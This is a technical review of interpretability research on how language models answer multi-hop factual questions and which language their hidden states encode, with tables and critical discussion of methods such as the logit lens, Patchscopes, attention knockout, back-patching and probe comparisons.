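The test of the first hop changed the prompt so that it no longer described Stevie Wonder and checked whether his score fell. One version replaced the song, giving "the singer of 'Thriller'", and the other replaced the relation, giving "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The second version is the harder test because a model that merely associates "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder would give him a high score in both the original prompt and the changed one. Comparing the same name at the same layer also removes much of the logit lens's fixed bias towards certain tokens. If the description made no difference, the original prompt would have the higher score half the time.

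The second-hop test asks whether the model uses the bridge once it has it. Yang and colleagues nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increases the recall score:

ĥˡ = hˡ + α∇EntRecˡ

They then measured whether the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt became more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured similarity using the cross-entropy between the two sets of predictions, averaged over both directions. They looked only at whether a very small nudge increased the similarity, so chance is again 50%. This test works even if the model is wrong about who Stevie Wonder's mother is, since it compares the two sets of predictions without using the correct answer.

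| Share of prompts that passed, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song replaced | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation replaced | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The first hop shows up clearly and improves with model size, while the second is weaker and does not improve. This could explain why larger models get better at single facts faster than at combining them.

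In the 7B model, 46% of prompts passed both tests when Yang and colleagues replaced the song, and 38% when they replaced the relation. They compare these figures with a baseline of 25%, the rate expected if each test were a coin flip. But if two unrelated tests had pass rates of 71% and 64%, about 45% of prompts would pass both, so the 46% figure adds little evidence that the two hops work together.

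The layers involved also weaken the case for the second hop. In the 7B model, that test peaked at layer 30, counting from 0. That leaves only layer 31 to both carry the change to the end of the prompt and look up the mother there. Some earlier layers also scored above chance, but by less. Yang and colleagues point out that they tested only one narrow route, through one layer at a time, so the true rate of two-hop reasoning could be higher.

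Results varied widely by question type. The 70B model passed the first-hop test more than 80% of the time on 38 of the 52 question types when the team replaced the relation, but it passed the second-hop test that often on only 5. When the bridge was a country described by its national anthem and the question asked for its president, the 7B model passed the first-hop test for 97% of prompts with the anthem replaced, and the second-hop test for 84%. Countries were also by far the easiest bridges in SOCRATES.

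### Answers that appear before their bridges

Liu and colleagues studied longer chains, where the order of the steps should be easier to see. They tested the "hop-aligned hypothesis" that the network resolves the hops in order, each at a higher layer than the last. Some models trained from scratch on artificial facts work this way, but Liu and colleagues doubt that models trained on ordinary text do.

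Their questions came from MQuAKE, a public dataset in which each question has two to four hops and every intermediate answer is labelled. They used GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B. For each model, the main analysis kept only the questions where it answered both the full question and every hop correctly. This left 609 two-hop, 330 three-hop and 275 four-hop questions for Llama 3, and 233, 133 and 42 for GPT-J.

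They then applied Patchscopes at every layer to the last token of the subject's name and the last token of the question, repeating each readout three times. Biran and colleagues had earlier used the same procedure on two-hop questions. The table shows, on average, the earliest layer at which the first bridge could be decoded at the subject and the earliest layer at which the answer could be decoded at the end of the question. The filtered columns come from a noise check described below.

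| Model and question | First bridge | Answer | First bridge, filtered | Answer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, two hops | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.43 | 11.53 |
| Llama 3, three hops | 4.08 | 4.64 | 4.67 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3, four hops | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.88 | 5.10 |
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.91 | 9.52 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.41 | 6.54 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.37 | 9.47 | 4.58 | 11.57 |

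On two-hop questions, Llama 3's hidden states follow the expected order, with the bridge decodable at layer 4.61 and the answer at layer 10.11. On four-hop questions the order reverses, with the answer decodable at layer 4.24 and the first bridge at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*. If the bridge really first forms at layer 5 or 6, an answer present at layer 4 can't depend on it.

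The reversed order is even clearer at the last token alone. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the first bridge is decodable there at layer 19.43, the second at 13.18, the third at 6.08 and the answer at 4.24. GPT-J has the same reversed order, from layer 13.00 for the first bridge down to 9.47 for the answer. This doesn't rule out hop-by-hop reasoning, because the model could resolve the bridges at the subject's position without using a readable copy of them at the last token. The last token is used to predict the next word, so it makes sense that the answer is the easiest thing to decode there.

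The relevant comparison is therefore between positions, and there the inversion is limited. The answer comes before the first bridge in only one of the six cases, Llama 3 on four-hop questions. For GPT-J on four-hop questions, the answer comes about four layers after the first bridge. Liu and colleagues also count cases where the answer comes before a later bridge. For Llama 3 on three-hop questions, for example, the answer comes at layer 4.64, before the second bridge at 7.41.

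### Recall and extraction

To explain the early answers, Liu and colleagues extend Geva and colleagues' account of single-fact recall, in which early MLPs add information about the subject and later attention extracts the answer. They propose that recall happens in two directions. In *vertical* recall, successive layers at one position retrieve facts about that position's entity, which can include the bridge. In *horizontal* recall, the words read so far make certain entities likely at later positions, including the final answer, even if the model hasn't worked out every bridge. Attention in the deeper layers then selects the information that fits the question.

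They write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes. In the notation for a k-hop chain, with e₀ as the subject and eₖ as the answer, it is roughly

P(eₖ) ≈ P(hop route) × P(e₁ | e₀, r₀) × … × P(eₖ | eₖ₋₁, rₖ₋₁) + P(direct route) × P(eₖ | direct route) + other routes

The product in the first term represents the hop-by-hop chain, and it shrinks with each added hop unless every step is certain. The direct route has no such product, so on this account it should matter more for longer questions and weaker models. The formula is a way of organising the idea, and Liu and colleagues don't estimate the routes' probabilities.

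Interventions test this idea by copying states from a run with a corrupted subject into a clean run. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting the subject's position, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, corrupting the early layers at those tokens did much less damage than corrupting the subject's position. Corrupting attention in the deep layers at the last token also had a clear effect that grew with the number of hops, as expected from the extraction step.

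Liu and colleagues compare the early signal at the last token to an intuition, which can tilt the choice of answer without changing the reasoning at earlier positions. The causal mask does prevent the signal from affecting those positions. However, neither Llama 3 nor GPT-J shows an early answer that also strongly affects the output. In Llama 3, the answer appears before the first bridge, but the early states at the last few tokens have little effect. In GPT-J, those states matter most, but the answer appears well after the first bridge.

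On this account, the hop-by-hop pattern in earlier studies is real but only the most probable of several routes. Two-hop questions show it clearly because the bridge is very likely to be recalled at the subject. In shortcuts, the direct route determines the answer. The account also covers failures. Even when Llama 3 could answer each hop separately, it got 41% of the two-hop questions and 59% of the four-hop questions wrong. In the failed cases, entities from later hops were less often decodable, and the right answer often didn't stand out at the last token even in deep layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model either didn't recall enough in the longer question or didn't extract what it had recalled.

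The account's flexibility is also a weakness, because almost any order of entities is compatible with it. An early bridge counts as the hop route, and an early answer counts as the direct route. The account makes firmer predictions about how the balance between the routes shifts with the number of hops and the strength of the model, and it should be judged on those results.

### How much an early answer shows

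An answer at layer 4 is too early for four lookups in a row, since a close relative of Llama 3 8B needed about four layers to recall a single fact in Hochman and colleagues' tests. If the readouts are right, the model reached the answer some other way. But the readouts could be wrong, or the model might have guessed.

The earliest decodable layer is a minimum, so one lucky mention of the right country in a shallow layer is enough to set it, and errors in the readout don't average out. Suppose each readout has a 1% chance of naming the answer by luck and any of the three repeats can count. The first ten layers then give 30 chances, and about 26% of questions would have a false early hit. Lucky hits are more likely for common answers than for obscure bridges. If longer chains more often end in something like a country or a language, luck alone could make the inversion grow with the number of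 hops.

Liu and colleagues recognise that shallow readouts are noisy and often mention countries and cities for no reason, so they measured how similar each generated text was to the original question and discarded the least similar 90%. They did this either across the whole dataset (a global filter) or separately for each question (the local filter in the table). In Llama 3, the four-hop inversion remains under both filters, but the gap shrinks from 1.37 layers to 0.78 with the local filter and 0.17 with the global one, where the answer is at layer 5.76 and the first bridge at 5.93. In GPT-J, the answer comes later than every bridge at the subject under both filters, for every number of hops. Liu and colleagues write that the inversion appears in all settings, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

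Filtering also moved the Llama 3 two-hop answer from layer 10.11 to between 11.5 and 12.2. Since changing the noise filter shifts the results by one or two layers, a gap of 1.37 layers is weak evidence.

The averages are also flawed because each covers only the questions where that entity was decodable at all, so the bridge and answer averages come from different sets of questions. Liu and colleagues' best response to this problem is a count over individual Llama 3 questions where both entities were decodable.

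| Llama 3 questions | Both decodable | Answer strictly earlier | Answer no later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| Three hops | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| Four hops | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

This is the strongest evidence for the inversion. On four-hop questions, the 95% confidence interval for strict inversion runs from 61.0% to 77.4%, so a few extreme cases can't explain it. Surprisingly, more than a third of individual two-hop questions also show an inversion, although the two-hop averages show none. Either Llama 3 often reaches two-hop answers without first forming a readable bridge, or the readout often puts the two entities in the wrong order. We can't tell which from the confidence intervals, because they measure sampling error and not errors in the readout. The count also excludes more than half of the four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly.

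A subtler problem is that the bridge may be harder to decode at the subject than the answer is at the end of the question. The answer is close to the form in which the model will output it, while the bridge only has to be in a form that later layers can use. Patchscopes often misses information in that form, as it did on most of the working paths that Hochman and colleagues found. A bridge could form at layer 3 and remain undecodable until layer 5 or 6, in which case the inversion would be an artifact of the readout. Patchscopes could also detect a bridge too early, if the description of a subject mentions the bridge. In Llama 3's two-hop questions, the bridge is decodable at layer 4.61 and the subject itself at 4.72, which is odd if the model has to identify the song before it can find the performer.

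Finally, the model may guess the answer from the relation words. A question that ends by asking for a continent has only a handful of possible answers, and the model can start to favour the likeliest one before it has processed the rest of the chain. Selecting questions that the model answered correctly makes this worse, because it favours questions where the likeliest guess was right. The filters wouldn't remove such guesses, because any continent is relevant to a question about continents. Guessing would also explain why the answer is less often decodable early in failed questions, where the guess was more likely to be wrong.

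The interventions help test this possibility because Liu and colleagues corrupted only the subject and left the relation words intact. A guess based on those words alone would be the same in both runs, so copying the state from one run to the other would do no damage. The damage in GPT-J therefore suggests that something specific to the subject reaches the last few tokens early. The weak effect in Llama 3 would be expected if its early answers were mostly guesses, but also if the model had the right answer early and didn't rely on it. The substitution test that Yang and colleagues used for the first hop could help distinguish these explanations. If the original answer is still decodable at layer 4 after the experimenter swaps in a subject that leads to a different answer, it came from the wording of the question and not from the chain of facts.

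## Decoding the language of hidden states

A word recovered from a hidden state may be in a different language from both the prompt and the answer. When Llama 2 7B translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens shows the English word "flower" in the middle layers, although the prompt contains no English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues used such readings in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) to examine the popular idea that models trained mostly on English "think" in English. Taken literally, this would mean that a model translates its input into English, works out the answer in English, and translates the answer back. The language that a probe assigns to a hidden state is called the state's *latent language*.

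### Prompts with one right answer

English makes up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, though even the Chinese share is 2.6 billion tokens. Wendler and colleagues tested the 7B, 13B and 70B versions on three tasks.

- **Translation:** the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate. German and Russian words served as sources too.
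- **Repetition:** the model copies a word in the same language, after four examples.
- **Cloze:** the model fills the gap in a short description, such as 'A "___" is used to play sports like soccer and basketball', after two examples.

Every prompt stops just after an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer. The team chose 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens in both Chinese and English. For these words, the logit lens gives the probability of each version directly. Words in other languages often take several tokens, so the team added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the word in a given language L:

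P(L) = Σ p(t), over every token t that can begin the word in L

For "flower", these tokens include "f", "fl" and "flow". The team dropped any word that starts with the same token as its English translation, such as the French "photographier". The totals for two languages don't have to add up to one, because the lens can also assign probability to unrelated tokens.

### Three phases

In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese goes through three phases on average. Applied to "fleur", they look like this.

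In layers 1 to 40, neither "flower" nor the Chinese 花 stands out. The lens spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, with an entropy of about 14 bits, compared with about 15 for a perfectly even spread over 32,000 tokens. Wendler and colleagues think the model is still joining tokens into words and larger units at this stage.

In layers 41 to 70, the entropy falls to 1 or 2 bits and "flower" is the most probable word. The French word gets no noticeable probability at any layer, so the English result doesn't come from a general tendency for the word to appear in every language the prompt involves.

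In layers 71 to 80, the probability moves from "flower" to 花.

The same sequence appeared in all three model sizes and almost all the languages tested, and in Mistral 7B, a model from another developer. The exception was repetition in Chinese, where the Chinese word rose alongside English or ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a word has its own token. All the Chinese words did, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones. Their Estonian test counts against this explanation. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers when Llama 2 7B copied Estonian words.

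### A concept or an English word

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 work in a *concept space*, rather than concluding that the model literally translates into English. On this account, the state at layer 50 represents the concept of a flower, along with other information such as the language the answer should be in. The output vector for "flower" lies closer to that concept than the vector for 花 does, because the model was trained on much more English. The lens therefore shows "flower", and the last layers turn the concept into a Chinese word.

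Their main evidence is a measure they call token energy, which compares a hidden state h with the output vectors u of all the tokens:

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, uₜ) over tokens t) / (average of cos²(uₛ, uₜ) over pairs of tokens)

A low token energy means that most of the hidden state points in directions that have little effect on the next-token scores. In the 70B model, token energy stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, just as the logit lens readings changed from English to Chinese. So the middle layers could hold a lot of information that the logit lens can't show.

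That makes the concept account possible without ruling out the literal one, since a state could contain both the English word "flower" and a great deal of context. The two accounts predict different results for words that have more senses in English than in the source language. The French "printemps" means only the season, whereas "spring" can also be a metal coil. If the model passed through the English word, the coil sense should sometimes interfere with the answer, which would not happen if it passed through a concept of the season. Wendler and colleagues mention psychological research on words that cover two concepts as a starting point for future experiments.

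### Whole sentences

One-word answers may be a special case. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four open models write sentences freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, they checked whether its English equivalent had appeared in the logit lens readings.

In one example, Llama 3.1 70B continues a French sentence about a boat. The English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appear in its hidden states before it writes "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but the grammatical words "du" and "le" do not appear in English first. More generally, in both Llama and Aya 23, a model built to cover 23 languages, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions and articles rarely did.

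Averaged over the four languages, Schut and colleagues found an English equivalent for 70% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 68% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 50% in Aya 23 35B. Some of these equivalents are spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch. The share was roughly lower for models with more multilingual training. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models rely on English more because they have less room for separate representations, but Aya, which had the lowest share, is half the size of Llama. The counts cover only English equivalents, so a state that made the word for water likely in five languages at once would be counted the same as one that favoured English alone.

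They also tried to change what the models wrote about by adding a *steering vector* to the hidden state. This vector is the difference between the hidden states for two kinds of text, such as sentences about love and sentences about hate. Vectors made from English sentences worked best for getting a chosen topic into a sentence in another language, even better than vectors made from that language. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language would work equally well if the space were universal, and conclude that the models choose their content words in something close to English.

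A concept space that leans towards English would give English vectors an advantage too, so this result doesn't distinguish Schut and colleagues' view from Wendler and colleagues'. English vectors might also be cleaner simply because the models represent English best.

Another of their experiments points to a shared representation. They mixed the hidden states for the same fact in two languages, in varying proportions:

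α h(hoofdstad van Canada) + (1 − α) h(capital of Canada)

If each state is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, mixing states should change only the language. As this predicts, accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages, though the models tended to answer in English. Schut and colleagues suggest that their disagreement with Wendler and colleagues may come from the tasks, since a translation prompt has one acceptable next word and free writing has many.

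The latent language isn't always English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of written reasoning in three models. Qwen-3 shifted to English in earlier layers than either Swallow, which was adapted to Japanese, or CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese. CAT-Thinking's decoded tokens were mostly Japanese from the early layers on, while the other two models showed many Chinese tokens.

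### Three probes on the same hidden states

These findings rely heavily on the logit lens, which has known biases. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether other probes produce the same results, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. It compared the raw logit lens with the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, and with a geometric probe called a Gaussian mixture.

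The geometric probe doesn't decode any words. For each layer, Bayazit and colleagues collected hidden states from up to 100 texts per language and fitted a Gaussian to each language. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped cloud with a centre μ and a spread Σ. They then calculated the probability that a new hidden state h belongs to language L:

P(L | h) = N(h; μ_L, Σ_L) / Σ_K N(h; μ_K, Σ_K)

Here N is the density of a language's cloud at the point h, and the sum covers all candidate languages K. The two lenses measure which language's words a state makes likely, while the mixture measures which language's text usually produces states near it.

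The team repeated the translation, repetition and cloze tasks and added ordinary questions in ten non-English languages. These questions have no single next word to look for, so the team took hidden states from the middle of each question, used each lens to generate short continuations from them, and labeled the language of the continuations with a language-identification program.

On these questions, the raw logit lens gave far more probability to English than the tuned lens or the mixture, which both mostly favoured the language of the question. The gap between the raw lens and the mixture was widest in the third quarter of the layers, especially in moderately multilingual models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the raw lens still gave English substantial probability where the mixture already favoured the question's language.

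Each probe's results depend partly on how it works. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, which is normally in the language of the task, so Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The mixture is trained on states that arise while the model reads each language, so it is well suited to recognising the language the model has just read. Its probabilities must also add up to one over the candidate languages, so it cannot label a state as belonging to none of them. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) traces failures of multilingual probes to anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to crowd into a few directions.

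Nobody can observe a model's latent language directly, and Bayazit and colleagues ran no interventions, so they can't determine which probe is right. Because the probes disagree, the claim that a model "works in English" is incomplete without the name of the probe used.

### More balanced training

Even with a single probe, English is weaker in models that handle more languages well. The table compares three models of similar size. Accuracy on INCLUDE, a test with questions in 44 languages, serves as a rough measure of how multilingual each model is.

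| | Llama 2 7B | Aya 23 8B | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE accuracy | 27.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |
| Logit lens, translation between languages other than English | English often keeps high probability across the layers | English is weaker | English is weakest, and the target language rises earlier |
| Mixture, when it favours a language other than the question's | Sometimes English, sometimes another language | Often English, for a limited stretch of layers | Almost always a language other than English |

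This fits the idea that the English lean comes from the mix of training text. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the models also differ in their tokenisers and training methods. The language mix also doesn't explain everything. OLMo 2 7B, whose training centred on English, had high confidence under the mixture probe in almost every layer, which suggests that the languages stay separate in its hidden states nearly throughout. In Llama 2 and Aya, that confidence dropped sharply near the start and recovered in the middle to late layers, while in Apertus it stayed low until late.

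Bayazit and colleagues also followed OLMo and Apertus through training, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. Most of the change happened in the late layers. In Apertus, both the lens and the mixture became much more confident in these layers between roughly 20% and 40% of the way through training. In OLMo, the mixture was confident from the first checkpoint, while the lens took longer to settle. The two probes seldom agreed on the language at any stage. Instruction fine-tuning, which often uses less multilingual data, made little difference to any of the readings.

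### Language information at every layer

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found that it is easy to tell which language a sentence is in from the hidden states at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. This should be hard in the middle layers if they worked purely with concepts.

They began with 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence to get one vector s, then averaged the vectors of each language to get its centroid c. The distance between a sentence and a language is the cosine distance:

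d(s, c) = 1 − cos(s, c)

At every layer, more than 96% of the sentences in each language were closest to their own language's centroid. For TED talk transcripts, the figure never fell below 92%.

Martins and Dunn conclude that language outweighs content in every layer, but this measure does not establish that. Suppose each vector is the sum of a content part and a language part, as in Schut and colleagues' mixing experiment. The three sets of sentences are translations of one another, so their centroids contain much the same average content and differ mainly in language. A Spanish sentence would then tend to lie nearest the Spanish centroid even if language made up only a small part of its vector.

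Their second experiment used 70 sentences that could be either Spanish or Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Native speakers of both languages confirmed that the sentences were ambiguous. In most layers, the sentences lay between the two clusters. Most were closer to Portuguese in the first three layers, but from layer 4 onwards they were usually closer to Spanish, which Martins and Dunn interpret as a default towards Spanish.

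At layer 8, 77% of the ambiguous sentences were closer to Portuguese. At layer 15, every test sentence was closest to French, including those with clear Spanish or Portuguese context. The centroids were built from parliamentary speeches, so they may be a poor reference for short news sentences at that depth. This seems more likely than the model treating every sentence as French.

The third experiment is more informative because it keeps the spelling of the measured words fixed. Martins and Dunn placed a sentence that was clearly in one language before the ambiguous one, then measured only the hidden states of the ambiguous sentence. Its vector moved towards the language of the added sentence, and in the French condition it moved much more in the middle layers than in the first and last ones. The middle layers must therefore have been responding to the context. Portuguese context moved the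 ambiguous sentences further than Spanish context did, as expected if they started out closer to Spanish.

Martins and Dunn trained a simple classifier on each layer to identify about 200 languages. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and between 0.88 and 0.90 at the others. Writing systems probably explain part of this performance. Classification was almost perfect for Thai, the only language in the data with Thai script, but scored at most 0.77 for Hindi, which shares its script with several others.

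These results contradict the strong form of the three-phase account, in which the middle layers hold no information about language. They are compatible with the view of Wendler and colleagues, who expected the middle layers to keep information about the target language alongside the concept. Martins and Dunn don't rule out shared concepts in those layers. The two studies also used different measurements. Martins and Dunn averaged the states at every word of the input sentence, whereas Wendler and colleagues looked only at the last token position, where the model computes its answer.

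### From a reading to a computation

Decoding "flower" from the middle layers is good evidence that the model has already computed the meaning of the answer, since the lens yields the right noun out of 32,000 tokens across hundreds of prompts. The language of the decoded word is harder to interpret, because a state can be related to several languages at once. In the translation prompt, the state might be nearest to an English output word while also encoding that the input was French and that the answer should be in Chinese. A raw lens, a tuned lens and a geometric probe could therefore give three different languages for that state and all be correct.

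Only an intervention can show whether the later layers use the English part of the hidden state. One test would be to remove whatever makes "flower" more likely than 花 in that state. If the model still answered 花, the state would decode to English only as a by-product of how the output vectors are arranged. If the model answered with the wrong noun, English would be part of how it reaches the meaning.

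Interventions suggest that the English signal is more than an artifact of the lens. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching and found that a general push towards English takes effect in the middle layers, one layer before the content does. The push worked just as well when it came from a different sentence, so it may only set the default output language, without helping to determine the content.

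## Interventions on the path of a multi-hop question

If a model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" by first identifying John Lennon, then changing its internal representation of Lennon should change the answer. Researchers have blocked the connection that would carry this representation to the end of the prompt, replaced the representation with another entity's, fed it back into lower layers, and edited the facts the model stores. Most of these experiments build on Biran and colleagues' account in *Hopping Too Late*, in which the model identifies the bridge entity (here, Lennon) in its early layers, passes it to the last token in the middle layers, and looks up the second fact there in the upper layers.

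### Finding the two hops

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To remove shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model could answer without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they drew one sample of questions it got right and another of questions it got wrong even though it could answer both hops separately. The samples range from 172 to 656 questions.

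They then ran Patchscopes, which has the model describe a hidden state in words, at the last token of the subject ("Imagine") and at the last token of the prompt ("is"). Depending on the model, they could decode the bridge at the subject in 46 to 75% of correct cases and 41 to 78% of failures, so most failures don't seem to come from missing the bridge. They could decode the answer at the last token in 71 to 86% of correct cases and 33 to 65% of failures, a larger difference than for the bridge.

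At the last token, the model's eventual answer was the top-scoring token in MLP outputs more often than in attention outputs (68.5% versus 28.8% in LLaMA 2 13B). In Geva and colleagues' account of single facts, attention brings the answer to this position. If the model instead looks up the second fact at the last token, rather than copying a finished answer there, MLPs should play a larger role.

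### Cutting the connection

Information about Lennon can only move from "Imagine" to "is" through attention. *Attention knockout* blocks that step. The experimenter sets the attention mask between the two positions to minus infinity, so that the last token gives zero weight to the subject, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Because information can pass in several layers, Biran and colleagues blocked seven consecutive layers at a time and checked whether the model stopped giving the right answer.

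They also used two readouts to look for the bridge at the last token. At least one of the three methods detected information passing between the positions in 78 to 97% of the correct cases. The table gives the average layer at which each stage first appeared in those cases.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge decodable at the subject | Information reaches the last token | Answer decodable at the last token |
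|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 12.8 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 |

All six models show the same order, but work on layer-order inversion gives reason to doubt that it holds for longer chains. Both that work and these averages are limited because they cover only the questions where a method detected something.

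The knockout blocks everything the last token could read from "Imagine", including the song's title. A model that went straight from the song to Yoko Ono, without first identifying Lennon, would also lose its answer. The knockout therefore shows that the answer depends on information from the subject's position, but not that this information includes Lennon.

Biran and colleagues also compared successes with failures, and report that in failures the model generally resolves the bridge later and moves information to the last token earlier. The first difference is clear in LLaMA 3 8B, where the bridge appears at layer 11.9 in failures and 8.9 in successes, but in two of the six models the bridge appears slightly earlier in failures. The second difference holds in five of the six models. However, a knockout counted as a hit in the failed cases if it changed the generated text at all, which is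 easier than making a model lose a correct answer. This looser criterion alone could make the first detected layer earlier in failures.

### Back-patching

If a model fails because Lennon arrives above the layers that store facts about him, then moving him back down should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at one position after a source layer, say layer 20.
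2. Run the same question again.
3. At a lower target layer, say layer 6, overwrite the hidden state at the same position with the saved one.
4. Let the later layers run as normal and read the answer.

Layers 7 to 20 now process their own earlier output. The intervention adds no outside information, and the experimenter doesn't need to know who the bridge entity is.

They tried every pair of source and target layers, separately for the subject and the last token, and counted a question as fixed if any pair produced the right answer.

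| Share of failed questions fixed by some back-patch | At the subject | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

The 66% figure is thus the best of twelve results, each of which already takes the best outcome for every question. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a higher and a lower layer, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each back-patch had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by luck, then with 496 independent attempts about 39% of questions would count as fixed, which is close to what the 32-layer LLaMA models achieved. The attempts are far from independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar states, so this calculation overstates the role of luck, but without a baseline for the 66% we can't tell by how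 much.

Back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers, but this result is uninformative because the same scoring counts an answer as kept if at least one pair left it intact.

The pattern of successes is better evidence that the lower layers hold the missing fact. At the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching worked most often when the source layer was high and the target layer low. But this could also be because a change in a low layer passes through more of the network and so has more chances to alter the answer. Back-patching may not involve a second lookup at all. In a third to two thirds of the failures, the right answer was already decodable at the last token, and a second run through the middle layers might strengthen that answer.

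A better control would repeat the whole search with saved states from unrelated questions. If those states produced "Yoko Ono" nearly as often, the fixes would be mostly luck. A second check would choose the best pair of layers on half of the questions and test only that pair on the rest. To test whether the lower layers look up the second fact, one could back-patch a state from a question about a different song and see whether the answer changes to that singer's spouse. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical method, partly because only some pairs of layers work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

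### Replacing the bridge

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a substitution test of this kind on the last token, but without the return to lower layers. In prompts such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", they replaced the last token's representation of France with that of China and checked whether the model answered "Renminbi". The answer changed to match in 85% of cases in LLaMA 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5 7B. When they replaced the relation instead, such as "official currency" with "capital", the answer changed to match in 56% and 55% of cases, respectively.

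This result is less likely to occur by chance than a successful back-patch, because the experimenters specify the new answer in advance. It shows that the later layers can apply the second relation to whatever bridge is present at the last token. They may not normally rely on that copy of the bridge, however, since a model might be able to use an inserted bridge that it would not have produced there itself.

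Yao and colleagues split the failures into two groups. In the first, which they call inconsistent, the model answers one question incorrectly but correctly answers another with the same bridge and second relation. For example, it might fail to name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country but succeed when asked about another Russian. In the second, the model never completes the second hop from that bridge, even though it has learned the necessary fact.

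| LLaMA 3 8B | Correct | Inconsistent | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge decodable at the subject | 63% | 75% | 49% |
| Bridge decodable at the last token | 68% | 60% | 18% |
| Average layer of the bridge at the last token | 13.2 | 9.8 | 21.1 |
| Answer decodable at the last token | 57% | 23% | 18% |

Only the last group looks like hopping too late. The bridge rarely reaches the last token, and when it does, it arrives around layer 21 of 32. In the inconsistent group, the bridge arrives earlier than in correct answers, but the model still fails. Yao and colleagues suggest that the signal is present but too weak to trigger the second lookup.

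The repair results fit this division. Back-patching worked better for the inconsistent cases, while copying the state directly from the subject to the last token usually worked better for the cases that always failed. Late arrival therefore seems to be one of several causes of failure, although here too, some fixes may have worked by chance because many patches were tried.

### When the bridge beats the answer

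Word order matters too. Biran and colleagues put both relations before the subject. Yu and colleagues studied the reverse order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". In that order, the bridge (Maria) has to form at the word "mother", before the model processes "spouse".

They traced these prompts with a method they call *logit flow*. It splits the output of every MLP and attention head into many small vectors, which they call neurons, and scores each by how much it raises the log-probability of the predicted token s when added to the hidden state:

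Imp(v) = log p(s | hˡ⁻¹ + v) − log p(s | hˡ⁻¹)

This finds neurons that promote the answer directly, mostly in deep layers. Neurons in shallow layers often matter only because they activate deeper ones. To find these shallow neurons, the method takes the 300 highest-scoring attention neurons and measures how strongly each earlier MLP neuron activates them. Adding up the scores by layer and position shows which layers and positions the prediction comes from.

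For a single fact such as "Mozart's mother is", the map shows four stages, which are the two rounds of enrichment and extraction described earlier. The first round happens at "Mozart". The second happens at "mother" and the last token, and it produces "Maria".

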